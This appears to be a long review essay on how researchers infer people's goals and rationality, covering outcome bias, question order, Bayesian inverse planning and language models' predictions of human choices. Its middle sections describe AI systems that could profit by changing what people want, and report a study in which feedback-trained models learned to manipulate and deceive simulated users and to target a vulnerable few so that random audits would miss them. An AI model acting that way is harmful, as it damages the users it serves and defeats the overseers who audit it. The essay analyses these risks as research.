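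Some people really are less biased than average and would get a high score by answering accurately, so a high score doesn't prove that someone is wrong about herself. Berthet's review considers only objective measures, based on how people perform in experimental tasks. In those tasks, how susceptible people are to one bias does little to predict how susceptible they are to another. A woman could therefore be right that she is unusually resistant to wasting money on failed projects but wrong that she is unusually resistant to overconfidence.

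Even a small blind spot could affect a planner model. Suppose Ines and Paul both refuse to sell shares that have halved in price. Each thinks they are being patient and the other is being stubborn. If a researcher asks them about their own decisions, both refusals will look like sensible ways to get what they want, but if she asks them about each other's, the same refusals will look like errors.

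The Allais experiments all asked people about their own choices. Some of the 17 people who finally sided with Allais might have called the same choices irrational if a stranger had made them. The blind spot could have made the axiom look less widely accepted than it is.

### How much agreement would be enough?

Policies that economists design to correct people's mistakes depend on much the same kind of agreement as a planner model does. Dietrich and colleagues argue that such a policy should correct only what people would themselves call errors. A policy that applies to everybody therefore has to rely on standards that almost everyone accepts. They discuss a test from the economist Itzhak Gilboa, under which behaviour is rational for a person if she doesn't want to change it after someone explains the analysis to her. Under this test, Savage's original choices would be irrational for Savage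 but rational for anyone who hears his argument and is unmoved.

By that measure, the sure-thing principle falls well short. If 17 of 29 people side with Allais, two of them picked at random will be on the same side only about half the time, roughly what we would expect by chance. Agreement on Nielsen and Rehbeck's axioms was much higher. But since 60 per cent of participants accepted all six, two picked at random would both accept all six only about 36 per cent of the time.

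These figures don't show how much people agree in general. Economists study Allais's problem because it divides people, and they have no reason to test whether people think it is a poor plan to put your hand on a hot stove to turn it off. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that people's assessments of irrationality often agree, which these figures don't contradict. But a planner model also has to cover the cases where people disagree.

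Judges who accept the same rule can still disagree about which choice was the mistake. Dietrich and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Everyone who accepts transitivity will agree that she made a mistake somewhere. If it was choosing z over x, she likes x best. If it was choosing x over y, she likes y best, and if it was choosing y over z, she likes z best. Three judges with the same standard could therefore send an assistant to buy three different things. In Allais's problem, one person might correct A to B and another, like Savage, might correct D to C. They would then disagree about how much more 500 million is worth to the chooser than 100 million.

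A cautious researcher could use only transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the two rules whose violation people seem to regard as a mistake. This would identify some errors, but it wouldn't reveal what anyone wants, because both rules require only that a person's choices be consistent with each other. Nora, who always orders tea, satisfies both rules whether she loves tea or hates it and reliably picks the drink she likes least.

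To rule out the second account of Nora, judges would have to agree on something about what she wants, as well as on her consistency. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's axioms, *first-order stochastic dominance*, involves such an assumption about money. It requires people to choose one gamble over another if, whatever amount we pick, it gives them a better chance of winning more than that amount. A judge who thinks this is the right choice must be assuming that people want money. Hardly anyone would dispute this about a cash prize, but it is an assumption about the reward function, and judges would need a similar one for everything else people might want.

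## How far do a person's judgements of rationality change, and can others change them?

A person may come to disagree with her own earlier judgement of whether someone acted rationally. Suppose Hana thinks in January that her brother was foolish to turn down a safe job, and by June she thinks he was sensible. Her standards may have shifted slowly, or somebody may have changed her mind by arguing with her, telling her how things turned out, or wording the question differently. A researcher can deal with slow change by asking Hana again from time to time. But if other people can shift her judgements whenever they like, asking again doesn't help much, because her latest answer may reflect only who spoke to her last.

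### Slow change

Researchers can measure slow change by giving the same people the same questions twice, as they did with a set of seven tasks that Berthet describes. The tasks test, for example, whether people keep putting money into failing projects, and whether they choose differently when the same option is described as a loss instead of a gain. The correlation between people's first and second scores was about 0.50. People who scored one standard deviation above average the first time would therefore score, on average, half a standard deviation above it the second time.

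Some of that difference is measurement error. If a task gives noisy scores, people who haven't changed will still score differently on the second attempt. The seven tasks' internal consistency, a rough guide to their noisiness, ranged from 0.54 to 0.77. A correlation of 0.50 is close to what we would expect from unchanged people on the noisiest task, but on the most consistent task it could partly reflect real change. The tasks mostly measure how well people make decisions, so they are only indirect evidence of how stable people's judgements of others' decisions are.

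A correlation also can't detect a change that affects everybody equally. If everyone in Hana's town became one point harsher about risky investments, the correlation between their old and new ratings would still be perfect. Scheffer and colleagues (2021), in *The rise and fall of rationality in language*, looked for such a broad shift in millions of books published between 1850 and 2019. Words such as "determine" and "conclusion" became more common after 1850, while "feel" and "believe" became rarer, but both trends reversed in recent decades. The reversal also appears in fiction, so a growing share of technical books can't fully explain it. This is weak evidence about judgements, though, because a reader in 1900 could have used different words from Hana's and still agreed with her about which investments were foolish.

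A more direct method would be to repeat an old experiment on judgements and see whether the results had changed. Psychologists did this with one experiment after 35 years, though they changed its design.

### One operation, two verdicts

Chest pain from a heart condition has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working, although he enjoyed his job. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. He can expect another 10 years without it and about 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years with it, so having the operation looks sensible unless he cares much more about the next few years than about later ones.

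Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, used cases like this to test whether people judge a decision by its result. In five studies, they described medical decisions and monetary gambles to undergraduates, along with how each turned out. The students rated the quality of the thinking, the decision maker's competence, or their willingness to let that person decide for them. They showed outcome bias, giving higher ratings when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had.

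The first of these studies had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of it online with 692 people. Each read that either the patient or his physician had decided to go ahead with the operation, and that it had either succeeded or failed. Before rating the decision, participants had to correctly answer questions about what they had read, including the 8 per cent death rate. The scale ran from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable).

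| Who decided | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Even after a failure, the average judge thought the decision slightly more right than wrong. Failure also made the judges disagree more, with the standard deviation of their ratings of the physician's decision rising from 0.84 after success to 1.55 after failure. A researcher who asked only about successes would therefore overestimate how much judges agree.

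Some participants also seem to have judged more than how well the physician planned. When Aiyer and colleagues asked participants to explain their ratings, 48 explanations raised ethical concerns. Of these, 45 came from people who had read that the physician decided, perhaps because they thought the choice belonged to the patient. That objection applies whether or not the operation works, yet 29 people raised ethical concerns after a failure and only 16 after a success.

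The effects in the original 1988 study were smaller, at 0.53 standard deviations for the physician and 0.21 for the patient. But its participants saw both outcomes, and some said they had repeated a rating because they remembered giving it, which would have reduced the measured effect. The study also had so few participants that the estimate for the physician was compatible with any effect from 0.06 to 0.99. Outcome bias has therefore persisted since 1988, but we can't tell from this comparison whether it has grown.

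Neither study asked anyone to rate the decision without knowing the result, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both. Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues (2019) added this comparison in *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*. They asked 46 parents of young children to rate other parents' decisions to reject an expert's advice. Each parent rated every decision from 1 to 7, once with no outcome, once with a good one and once with a bad one, and saw the good and bad versions a week apart.

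Parents rated a decision about recreational sport 5.20 when it turned out well and 2.85 when it turned out badly. Their ratings of a decision not to vaccinate differed much less, at 1.76 after a good outcome and 1.26 after a bad one. The researchers had predicted that parents would show more outcome bias when the stakes were high, but they found the reverse. One explanation is that parents with firm views about vaccination ignored how one case turned out. Another is that a rating of 1.76 can't fall far on a scale that stops at 1. In some cases, good outcomes shifted the ratings further from the no-outcome rating than bad ones did.

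Outcome bias leads judges to mistake luck for skill, which distorts a planner model based on their judgements. If two physicians make the same decision about identical patients and only one patient recovers, a researcher who relies on the judges will attribute a worse planner to the physician whose patient didn't. Averaging over many cases would reduce the effect of luck, but some unfairness would remain, because a surgeon who accepts the most dangerous cases will have more failures, and so lower ratings, even if every operation was the patient's best chance.

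### Should the outcome count?

Calling something a bias is odd if the people who do it think they are right to. Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether they should take the outcome into account, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average answer in each of the four groups was between 4.13 and 4.49. Most participants therefore accepted the standard they were following, at least once they had given their ratings.

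Only 44 people, about 6 per cent of the sample, said that outcomes should not count. They broke their own rule and showed the bias too, giving an average rating of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations. Because the group is so small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08 standard deviations. The experiment is much better evidence that outcomes change people's judgements than that people regard the change as a mistake.

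People who had read about a success also thought outcomes mattered slightly more than people who had read about a failure did (4.44 versus 4.20). So a researcher can't find out which verdicts to discard just by asking judges what should count, because their answers may also depend on the outcome they read about.

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when it is justified to judge by results. One clear case is when the judge knows less than the person who decided. Suppose half of all surgeons are careful and lose 8 per cent of their patients, and the other half are careless and lose 24 per cent. If all Hana knows is that a patient died, the probability that the surgeon was careless is

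0.24 / (0.24 + 0.08) = 0.75

Someone who doesn't know everything the surgeon knew and did would be right to think worse of the surgeon after the patient dies. If she already knows all of that, the death gives her no further information about the decision. The participants in these experiments were supposed to have this full knowledge, but some may have doubted that they did, since in ordinary life a failed operation often suggests that somebody missed something.

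Berthet's own test for outcome bias weakens this excuse. It describes a student who goes to a party two days before an important exam, stays until the early hours and passes anyway. Another student gets stuck in traffic on the way to an exam and decides to walk as fast as he can, but arrives too late to sit it. Someone who rates the decision to party above the decision to walk has ignored a good deal of information about how sensibly each student behaved.

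### Hindsight and the order of questions

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, after an event, to overestimate how likely it was. The Koreans who read about the late seminarian may have shown it. It differs from outcome bias, which Hana shows when she marks the physician down despite knowing that the risk of death was 8 per cent.

Berthet measured hindsight bias by asking students to pick the odd word out of four and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Later the students learned whether they had been right and tried to recall their original confidence. For each answer, the score is

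(recalled confidence − original confidence) × a

where a is 1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. Suppose Hana's confidence was 3. If she learns that she was right and remembers it as 4, she scores 1. If she learns that she was wrong and remembers it as 2, she also scores 1, because in both cases her memory has moved towards the truth. An earlier study found that this kind of test measures individual differences less reliably than the tests for six other biases, so a researcher would find it hard to correct each judge's verdicts for her personal degree of hindsight.

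A judge's answers can change even when she learns nothing new. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on Schuman and Ludwig's *The norm of even-handedness in surveys as in life* (1983) for the effect of question order. An invented example illustrates the norm. Hana would like her country to tax goods from a neighbouring country. If a survey asks about this tax first, she says yes, and may then feel obliged to let the neighbour tax her country's goods too. If the survey asks about the neighbour's tax first, she may say no and then feel obliged to reject her own country's tax as well.

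Judgements about mistakes could shift in the same way. Ines kept her falling shares and called it patience. If the researcher asked about her shares first, she might feel she had to call Paul patient too. If the researcher asked about Paul first, she might call him stubborn and then have to decide whether she was any different. An earlier question can also set a standard of comparison. Someone who has read about a man who bet his house at a casino may then find the heart patient very prudent.

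*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews many such effects, including whether a question offers a middle answer and the order in which it lists the options. As described earlier, even recalling a "rational" or a "reasonable" act changed how much money people offered to share. Researchers can measure effects like these by asking different people the questions in different orders. But if the order changes the verdicts, they still have to decide which order's verdict to use, or whether to average the two.

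### A system that can change the verdicts it learns from

An experimenter usually has no stake in which verdict a judge gives. But a system that learns what Hana wants from her behaviour and verdicts, and then scores itself by how well it satisfies her, might score higher by changing her than by serving her. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a mild case in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the product. They say a system *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her policy leads to high regret by that function.

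In their model, the system has one decision to make. It can leave Hana alone, or it can change her so that she perfectly pursues some other reward function, which the system chooses. Suppose Hana is rational and gets 0.5 from an evening of painting and 0.2 from an evening of scrolling through videos. If the system changed her, she would scroll every evening as though it were worth 1, the highest value allowed. Three decompositions fit her behaviour before and after the change:

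- She plans perfectly throughout, and after the change she really does want to scroll.
- She wants to paint throughout, but after the change her planner makes her scroll whatever she wants.
- After the change, her planner makes her scroll whatever she wants, and by coincidence she now wants to scroll.

Most people would say that she still wants to paint, but watching her scroll can't confirm it. Suppose the system mostly agrees with them. It gives a small probability, ε, to the possibility that the changed Hana would really want to scroll. Leaving her alone is worth 0.5 in either case. Changing her has an expected value of

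ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0.2

With ε at 0.05 this comes to 0.24, so the system leaves her alone. But it may choose what to change her into. Suppose Hana gets 0.48 from jigsaws, and the system could make her pursue them as if nothing were better. The expected value is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.506, slightly more than 0.5. A system that maximises expected reward would therefore make her pursue jigsaws instead of painting, even though it is 95 per cent sure that she would rather paint.

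In this example, Hana loses only 0.02 an evening by her original wants. While ε stays at 0.05, no change the system rates as worthwhile can make her lose more than about 0.026. The risk is much greater if the system takes her later verdicts at face value. Suppose something has already turned her into a scroller, and she now says that scrolling is a sensible way to spend an evening. If the system treats this as evidence and raises ε to 0.5, it values keeping her that way at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. It will then rank the scroller above the painter, and she will lose 0.3 an evening if she still wants to paint.

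The incentive to interfere is stronger if Hana isn't rational to begin with. Suppose she prefers painting but scrolls out of habit on half her evenings, so her average reward is 0.35. A system that was certain of what she wants could raise this to 0.5 by taking control of her evenings. By Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, the system could even count as overriding her if it didn't take control, because leaving her alone has a regret of 0.15. They acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination, which Hana would probably mention if asked why she objected.

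### When wants change

Armstrong and Mindermann keep Hana's original reward function as the standard, however much the system changes her behaviour. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a person a different reward function for each *cognitive state*. A cognitive state includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates an action, and the system's actions can change it.

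Their main example is Bob, whose system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob values each day with conspiracy content at −100 and each day without it at 10. One day of the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values further content at 100 a day. If we score each day by what Bob thinks at the time, the totals are:

| Days | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
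|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third day onwards, a system that maximises the total will convert him. Judged by his original wants, ten days of conspiracy theories are worth −1,000. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble this one, because each click records what a user wants at that moment, after everything the system has shown him.

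They compare eight ways of deciding which of Bob's evaluations should count, and find a serious weakness in each.

| Which evaluation counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Rewards the system for making him easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | Ignores whatever he wanted earlier |
| Bob's at the start | May stop him from ever changing his mind |
| The one he would have had at each moment without the system | Prevents the system from helping him improve on that, and may still reward harmful influence |
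| Bob's at each moment, but the system may not alter how he changes | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Bob's now, ignoring everything later | Still rewards clickbait |
| One version of Bob that somebody selects as correct | Somebody has to select it |
| Every version of Bob must like the result at least as well as having no system | Often allows only inaction |

Relying on Bob's first set of wants can also go wrong in a less obvious way. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. If his assistant encourages him, he achieves this ambition, but in the process he becomes someone who hates being a poet and no longer has the ambition.

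Even if we knew every number in Bob's table, we couldn't tell whether the influence was bad. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is tired and lying on her sofa with her phone. An artificial personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she values a nudge at −100, but once she is moving she values nudges at 100 and is glad of the first one. Her case is mathematically the same as Bob's, so a rule based only on the numbers must give the same answer for both. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and wouldn't want anyone to convert Bob.

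These examples are hypothetical, but researchers have trained language models that do something similar to simulated people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, rewarded models for positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly. An auditor who checked thirty users at random would have about a 55 per cent chance of meeting no vulnerable ones. A system that learned about planning from people's verdicts in this way might likewise find the few judges whose standards were easiest to shift.

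Real people can be persuaded too. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. They did not measure judgements of rationality.

### Good argument or manipulation?

People can change somebody's judgement without manipulating them. Suppose Hana calls the heart patient reckless because she thinks half of all patients die from the operation. A friend tells her the real figure is 8 per cent, and she changes her mind. Her new verdict is clearly better than her old one. Savage also thought his revised judgement of Allais's gambles was better than his first. A researcher who threw out every verdict influenced by others would lose these improvements and have very little left, since people learn many of their standards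 from other people.

So we need a way to tell improvement from manipulation. Asking judges afterwards whether they are glad they changed isn't enough, because Bob the conspiracy theorist is glad. Asking their permission beforehand would protect Bob, but it would also leave Diana on her sofa. Asking permission also works badly for arguments, because Hana can't know whether an argument is good until she has heard it.

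A better test is whether the same method could just as easily have produced the opposite verdict. Hearing that the heart operation succeeded raises a judge's opinion of the decision to operate, and hearing that it failed lowers it, although the decision was the same. Reversing the order of two questions may also move a judgement either way. We learn nothing about the decision from such changes. Hana's friend can't produce either verdict as easily, because if he is honest he can't quote whatever death rate suits him.

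This test would also flag some honest arguments. In the experiments on Savage's axiom, each side's argument persuaded some people, and a clever speaker can often support either side using only true statements. It might be fairer to let the judge hear both sides and then see what she concludes. That would make it harder for a system to sway her by selecting facts, although a system that wrote both arguments could still make one of them weak.

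The researcher could also tell the judge how she was influenced and ask whether she wants to keep her verdict. A judge who learns that other people rated the same operation 1.81 because it succeeded may decide that her own 0.45 was unfair. Drawing attention to the right information can also help. Aiyer and colleagues cite research by Sezer and colleagues in which people showed less outcome bias after the researchers made the decision maker's intentions more prominent. But telling a judge how she was influenced won't change her mind if she thinks that results ought to matter, and Bob might read how the system changed his judgement and be glad that it did.

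Philosophers have proposed a more demanding standard, which is what the judge would say if she were fully informed, impartial and calm. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such a state. A researcher would have to guess what Hana would say in that state, and the guess would depend on the researcher's own view of good judgement.

Whichever test a researcher uses, somebody has to decide which things should influence a verdict. Most of the 692 people who judged the heart operation said that the outcome should count, though it seems obvious that the death rate should count and the patient's luck should not.

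## How do Bayesian models explain the way people read one another's actions?

To judge whether somebody acted sensibly, people first have to guess what that person was trying to do. Cognitive scientists have built Bayesian models of how people make these guesses, and in simple settings the models come close to people's average guesses. Each model contains a planner, so it is also a hypothesis about the planner that people attribute to one another.

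### From a route to a destination

An inverse planning model starts with a *prior*, which is how likely each goal seems before the person does anything. The planner supplies the *likelihood*, the probability that the person would act this way if they had a given goal. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose Clara watches her neighbour Yusuf leave home on a Saturday morning. She knows he is going to either the café or the library. He often has breakfast out, so she gives the café a prior probability of 0.7 and the library 0.3. He can walk along the high street or the canal:

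| Destination | By the high street | By the canal |
|---|---|---|
| Café | 5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Library | 7 minutes | 5 minutes |

Yusuf takes the canal path. This is the quickest way to the library, but it is a two-minute detour if he wants the café. Clara treats him as Boltzmann-rational and assumes that every minute of walking costs him the same. The probability that he would make this detour on his way to the café is then

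P(canal | café) = e^(−7β) / (e^(−7β) + e^(−5β)) = 1 / (1 + e^(2β))

where β measures how reliably he takes the quicker route. If β is 1, this comes to 0.12, and the probability that he would take the canal to the library is 0.88. Clara multiplies each of these by its prior:

Library: 0.88 × 0.3 = 0.264

Café: 0.12 × 0.7 = 0.084

The library's share of the total is 0.264 / 0.348, or about 0.76. Before he set out, she thought the café was the more likely destination, but now she thinks the library is about three times as likely as the café.

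She would have reached a different answer if she had assumed a different planner. If she thought Yusuf hardly cared about time and set β at 0.25, she would give the library only 41 per cent and still favour the café. With β at 3, she would give the library over 99 per cent. She can't work out β from this one walk. Inverse planning gets past Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result only by assuming a planner and a prior. This is not an objection to inverse planning as psychology, because psychologists want to know whether people make the same assumptions.

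### Aliens in a maze

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared models of this kind with people's judgements. Sixteen people from MIT's pool of volunteers watched animations of small circles moving around simple mazes. The researchers described the circles as intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three places marked A, B and C. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each place was to be the goal.

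Some mazes differed only in whether a wall had a gap in it. When an alien walked round the end of a solid wall, participants thought A and B were about equally likely to be its goal, because this was the shortest way to both. When the wall had a gap that led towards B and the alien took the same path, they thought B less likely, since an alien heading there could have gone through the gap.

People can explain an odd route in several ways. If Yusuf goes by the canal and then turns up at the café, Clara might think he was walking carelessly, had changed his mind, or had stopped to post a letter. Baker and colleagues built a model for each explanation. The first gave the alien a single fixed goal and treated any departure from the shortest path as noise. The second let the goal change along the way, and the third allowed an errand, or *subgoal*. They compared these models with a rule of thumb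 based only on the alien's latest step.

In a second experiment, 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the alien had had in mind at some earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal from one or more starting points, then predicted its route from a new one. These are the correlations between each model's predictions and people's average answers:

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
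|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb predicted judgements of the current goal almost as well as the best model did, because most aliens were clearly walking towards something. It failed when the latest step could have led to either A or B but the earlier path favoured A. In some of these cases, participants remembered the earlier path and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule of thumb gave the two about equal probability.

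The subgoal model did best in the route task, where some aliens kept passing through the same out-of-the-way square. Participants expected those aliens to pass through it again, even from a new starting point, and were more confident when the detour was long or the alien had made it from several directions. Clara would likewise be more confident that Yusuf would pass a certain postbox again if he always passed it, wherever he was coming from.

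The experimenters told participants that the aliens were moving towards goals, which ruled out an alien that wants to reach B but reliably walks away from it. The experiments therefore show how people use the assumption that others act sensibly, but not that people would make it unprompted. Baker and colleagues do cite evidence that adults see intentions in moving shapes even when told not to, and experiments in which infants between six and twelve months old expected such shapes to take efficient routes.

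### What a goal is worth

Clara might also want to know how badly Yusuf wants his coffee. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) gave the name *naive utility calculus* to the everyday expectation that people generally choose whatever brings them more utility. The utility of a plan is the value of reaching the goal minus the cost of getting there, and both belong to the person's reward function.

Suppose a woman climbs six flights of stairs to one café and a single flight to another, and each flight takes her one unit of effort. If she climbs only when a café is worth the effort, the upper café must be worth at least six units to her and the lower one at least one. An observer who knows nothing else should guess that she prefers the upper one.

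Infants seem to make the same guess. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), infants watched an agent reach two goals equally often but work harder to reach one of them. They expected the agent to prefer the goal it had worked harder for. This held in three experiments that varied the height, width or slope of the obstacle. The result fits Armstrong's suggestion that people have a built-in way of interpreting one another, though the infants could also have learned it by watching people in their first ten months.

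To read most real behaviour, we also have to consider what the person knew. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a hungry student and some food trucks. The student leaves his office and sees a Korean truck. He walks past it, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. The 16 participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, which wasn't on campus that day. The model produced the same result. It calculates what the student can see from each spot and how this changes his beliefs, then which route makes sense given those beliefs and a small penalty for every step.

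The researchers compared this model with versions that lacked one of its parts. They also tried a model based on motion cues, such as whether the student was moving towards a truck, and fitted the weight of each cue to the ratings. In a further experiment, participants knew which food a man preferred and had to work out from his route where three hidden food carts stood.

| Model | Correlation with ratings of desires | With ratings of beliefs | With guesses about hidden carts |
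|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

When the effort of walking was removed from the model, its predictions about beliefs lost nearly all their accuracy. If walking takes no effort, the student might look behind the building for no particular reason, so an observer learns little about what the student expected to find there.

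The full model predicted people's ratings of desires well mostly because it distinguished seven broad kinds of scenario, such as going straight to the nearest truck or checking behind the building and coming back. Within each kind, its predictions were almost unrelated to people's ratings, although those ratings hardly varied.

The researchers also analysed only 73 of their 78 scenarios, because the student's behaviour in the other five was inconsistent with a rational agent. Those five matter a great deal for judgements of rationality. Participants who saw him walk in a way that served no plausible purpose would have had to attribute either a mistake or a strange desire to him. Their answers might have shown how people divide behaviour between planner and reward function when the usual assumption of rationality fails.

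### One sweet or four

People can also infer preferences from a single choice. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017), participants ranked 47 choices between sets of items by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular item.

In one of these choices, somebody takes a single sweet, X, and turns down four other single sweets. In another, somebody takes a bag containing X and three other sweets and turns down a bag with only one. Participants thought the first choice was much stronger evidence that the person likes X, and on average ranked it the strongest of all 47.

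The model explains why. It adds up the values of the sweets in each option and assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational. Suppose every other sweet is worth 1, β is 1, and X is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3:

| Choice | Probability if X is worth 1 | Probability if X is worth 3 | Resulting probability that X is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone, over four other single sweets | 0.20 | 0.65 | 76% |
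| X and three others, over one sweet | 0.95 | 0.99 | 51% |

Almost anybody would take four sweets over one, so the choice reveals very little about whether the chooser loves X. A judge could go wrong by asking only how well a love of X would explain the choice, an error psychologists call *pseudo-diagnostic* inference. A love of X explains choosing the larger bag better than choosing the single sweet (0.99 against 0.65), but choosing the single sweet is better evidence of that love.

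Older theories in social psychology relied on a list of features, such as whether the chosen option was the only one with X. Jern and colleagues object that these theories never supplied a complete list, or a rule for cases in which two features support opposite conclusions. An inverse model needs neither, because its conclusions follow from its assumption about how people choose. Its predictions agreed with participants' rankings. In a second experiment, participants compared pairs of choices and said which gave better evidence of a preference, and the model predicted a result that earlier theories couldn't explain.

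In a further experiment, participants didn't expect others to maximise utility perfectly. People therefore seem to model a stranger as a planner who makes some errors.

### Allowing for Yusuf's habits

In the maze experiment on predicting routes, the researchers told participants that each new alien might differ from earlier ones and that they should ignore what they had seen before. Clara has no reason to ignore what she has seen of Yusuf, and she may know that he dawdles or always goes the same way.

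Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, propose that observers expect a person to be efficient compared with how that person usually moves. In their first experiment, people quickly learned an agent's peculiar movements and discounted them when working out what it was doing. In the second, people explained movements in their own words. Whether they gave a superfluous movement a purpose depended on how efficient the agent was compared with its usual movements, not on the path's objective efficiency. So if a brisk walker circles a tree, we wonder what he wanted there, but we probably wouldn't wonder this about a man who always meanders.

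We can rework Yusuf's detour on this basis. Suppose Clara has often seen him go by the canal even when it took him four minutes longer. A simple way to allow for this is to subtract four minutes from every canal route when she predicts what he will do:

| Destination | High street | Canal, adjusted for Yusuf | Probability that he takes the canal (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.88 |
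| Library | 7 minutes | 1 minute | 0.998 |

She then multiplies by the same priors as before:

Library: 0.998 × 0.3 = 0.299

Café: 0.88 × 0.7 = 0.616

The probability of the library is now 0.299 / 0.915, or about 33 per cent, down from 76. Yusuf took the same route and Clara kept the same β and priors, but now she thinks he is going for breakfast. If a visitor she had never seen took the canal and she gave him the same priors, she would still guess the library.

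Clara thus seems to use different but overlapping planners for Yusuf and the visitor. She expects both to save time, and she adds a correction for the one she knows. This resembles a shared-form model with a parameter that she adjusts as she learns about each person. If people read one another this way, a single human planner model does not describe the process well.

The best-fitting values of β in the maze experiments also suggest some flexibility. They were 2 for judgements of the current goal, 0.5 for the earlier goal and 5 for the next route. But participants may have been responding to the task rather than to individual aliens. In the experiment on earlier goals, participants may have expected more erratic behaviour because they had been told that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. In the route experiment, the aliens' paths were actually less erratic.

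Alternatively, Yusuf may like the canal enough to give up four minutes for it. Clara's correction would then reflect something she has learned about his reward function, and she could be using one planner for everybody. Her calculation would be the same whether he enjoys the water or takes that path from habit. An assistant would have to know which is true before it could help him, as with the gym member. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger mention emotional states and personal idiosyncrasies as causes of inefficient movement, but an observer can discount an idiosyncrasy without deciding whether it is a want or a failing.

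People who allow for the way someone walks may not allow for his errors in general. For example, Clara may allow for Yusuf's wandering and still take his gym contract as proof that he means to go.

### Sixteen judges and one average

In the maze and food-truck experiments, the researchers compared their models with average ratings, which can hide disagreement. Suppose 16 neighbours see Yusuf take the canal path. Eight think he always hurries and set β at 3, so they give the library a probability of 99 per cent. The other eight think he hardly notices the time and set β at 0.25, so they give it 41 per cent. A model with β at about 0.85 would match the average of 70 per cent, but not the judgement of any neighbour.

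Differences in how people judge could easily go unnoticed. In Kryven's maze experiment, for example, a minority judged by the result instead of the search. A single model fitted to everyone's average would mostly have described the majority. Researchers could avoid this by fitting a model to each judge, but they would need many ratings from every person.

A model's predictions can also correlate highly with people's ratings without being close to them. If people rate three goals at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and a model predicts 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, the correlation is perfect, although the model's predictions barely differ. Similarly, in the food-truck experiment, predictions based on motion cues correlated with people's ratings of beliefs about as well as the full model's did, but they covered too narrow a range and mostly fell into two clusters.

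### Do language models expect too much of people?

A language model that predicts what people will do must rely on some assumptions about planning, even if nobody has written them down. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict the choices people had made in 9,831 problems that involved choosing between gambles.

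The researchers compared the predictions and the real choices with the rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value in money. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated with this rule at 0.94, compared with 0.48 for people's choices. If we treat every answer as a choice of one gamble or the other, the errors Liu and colleagues report imply that people went against the rule in about 26 per cent of problems, and that GPT-4o predicted they would do so in about 3 per cent.

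The models did not do well without step-by-step reasoning either. GPT-4-Turbo's answers then fitted a pattern of sometimes ignoring the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its predictions became less rational and closer to people's actual choices. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may learn from books and articles that people are more rational than they are, because editors have removed many of the mistakes.

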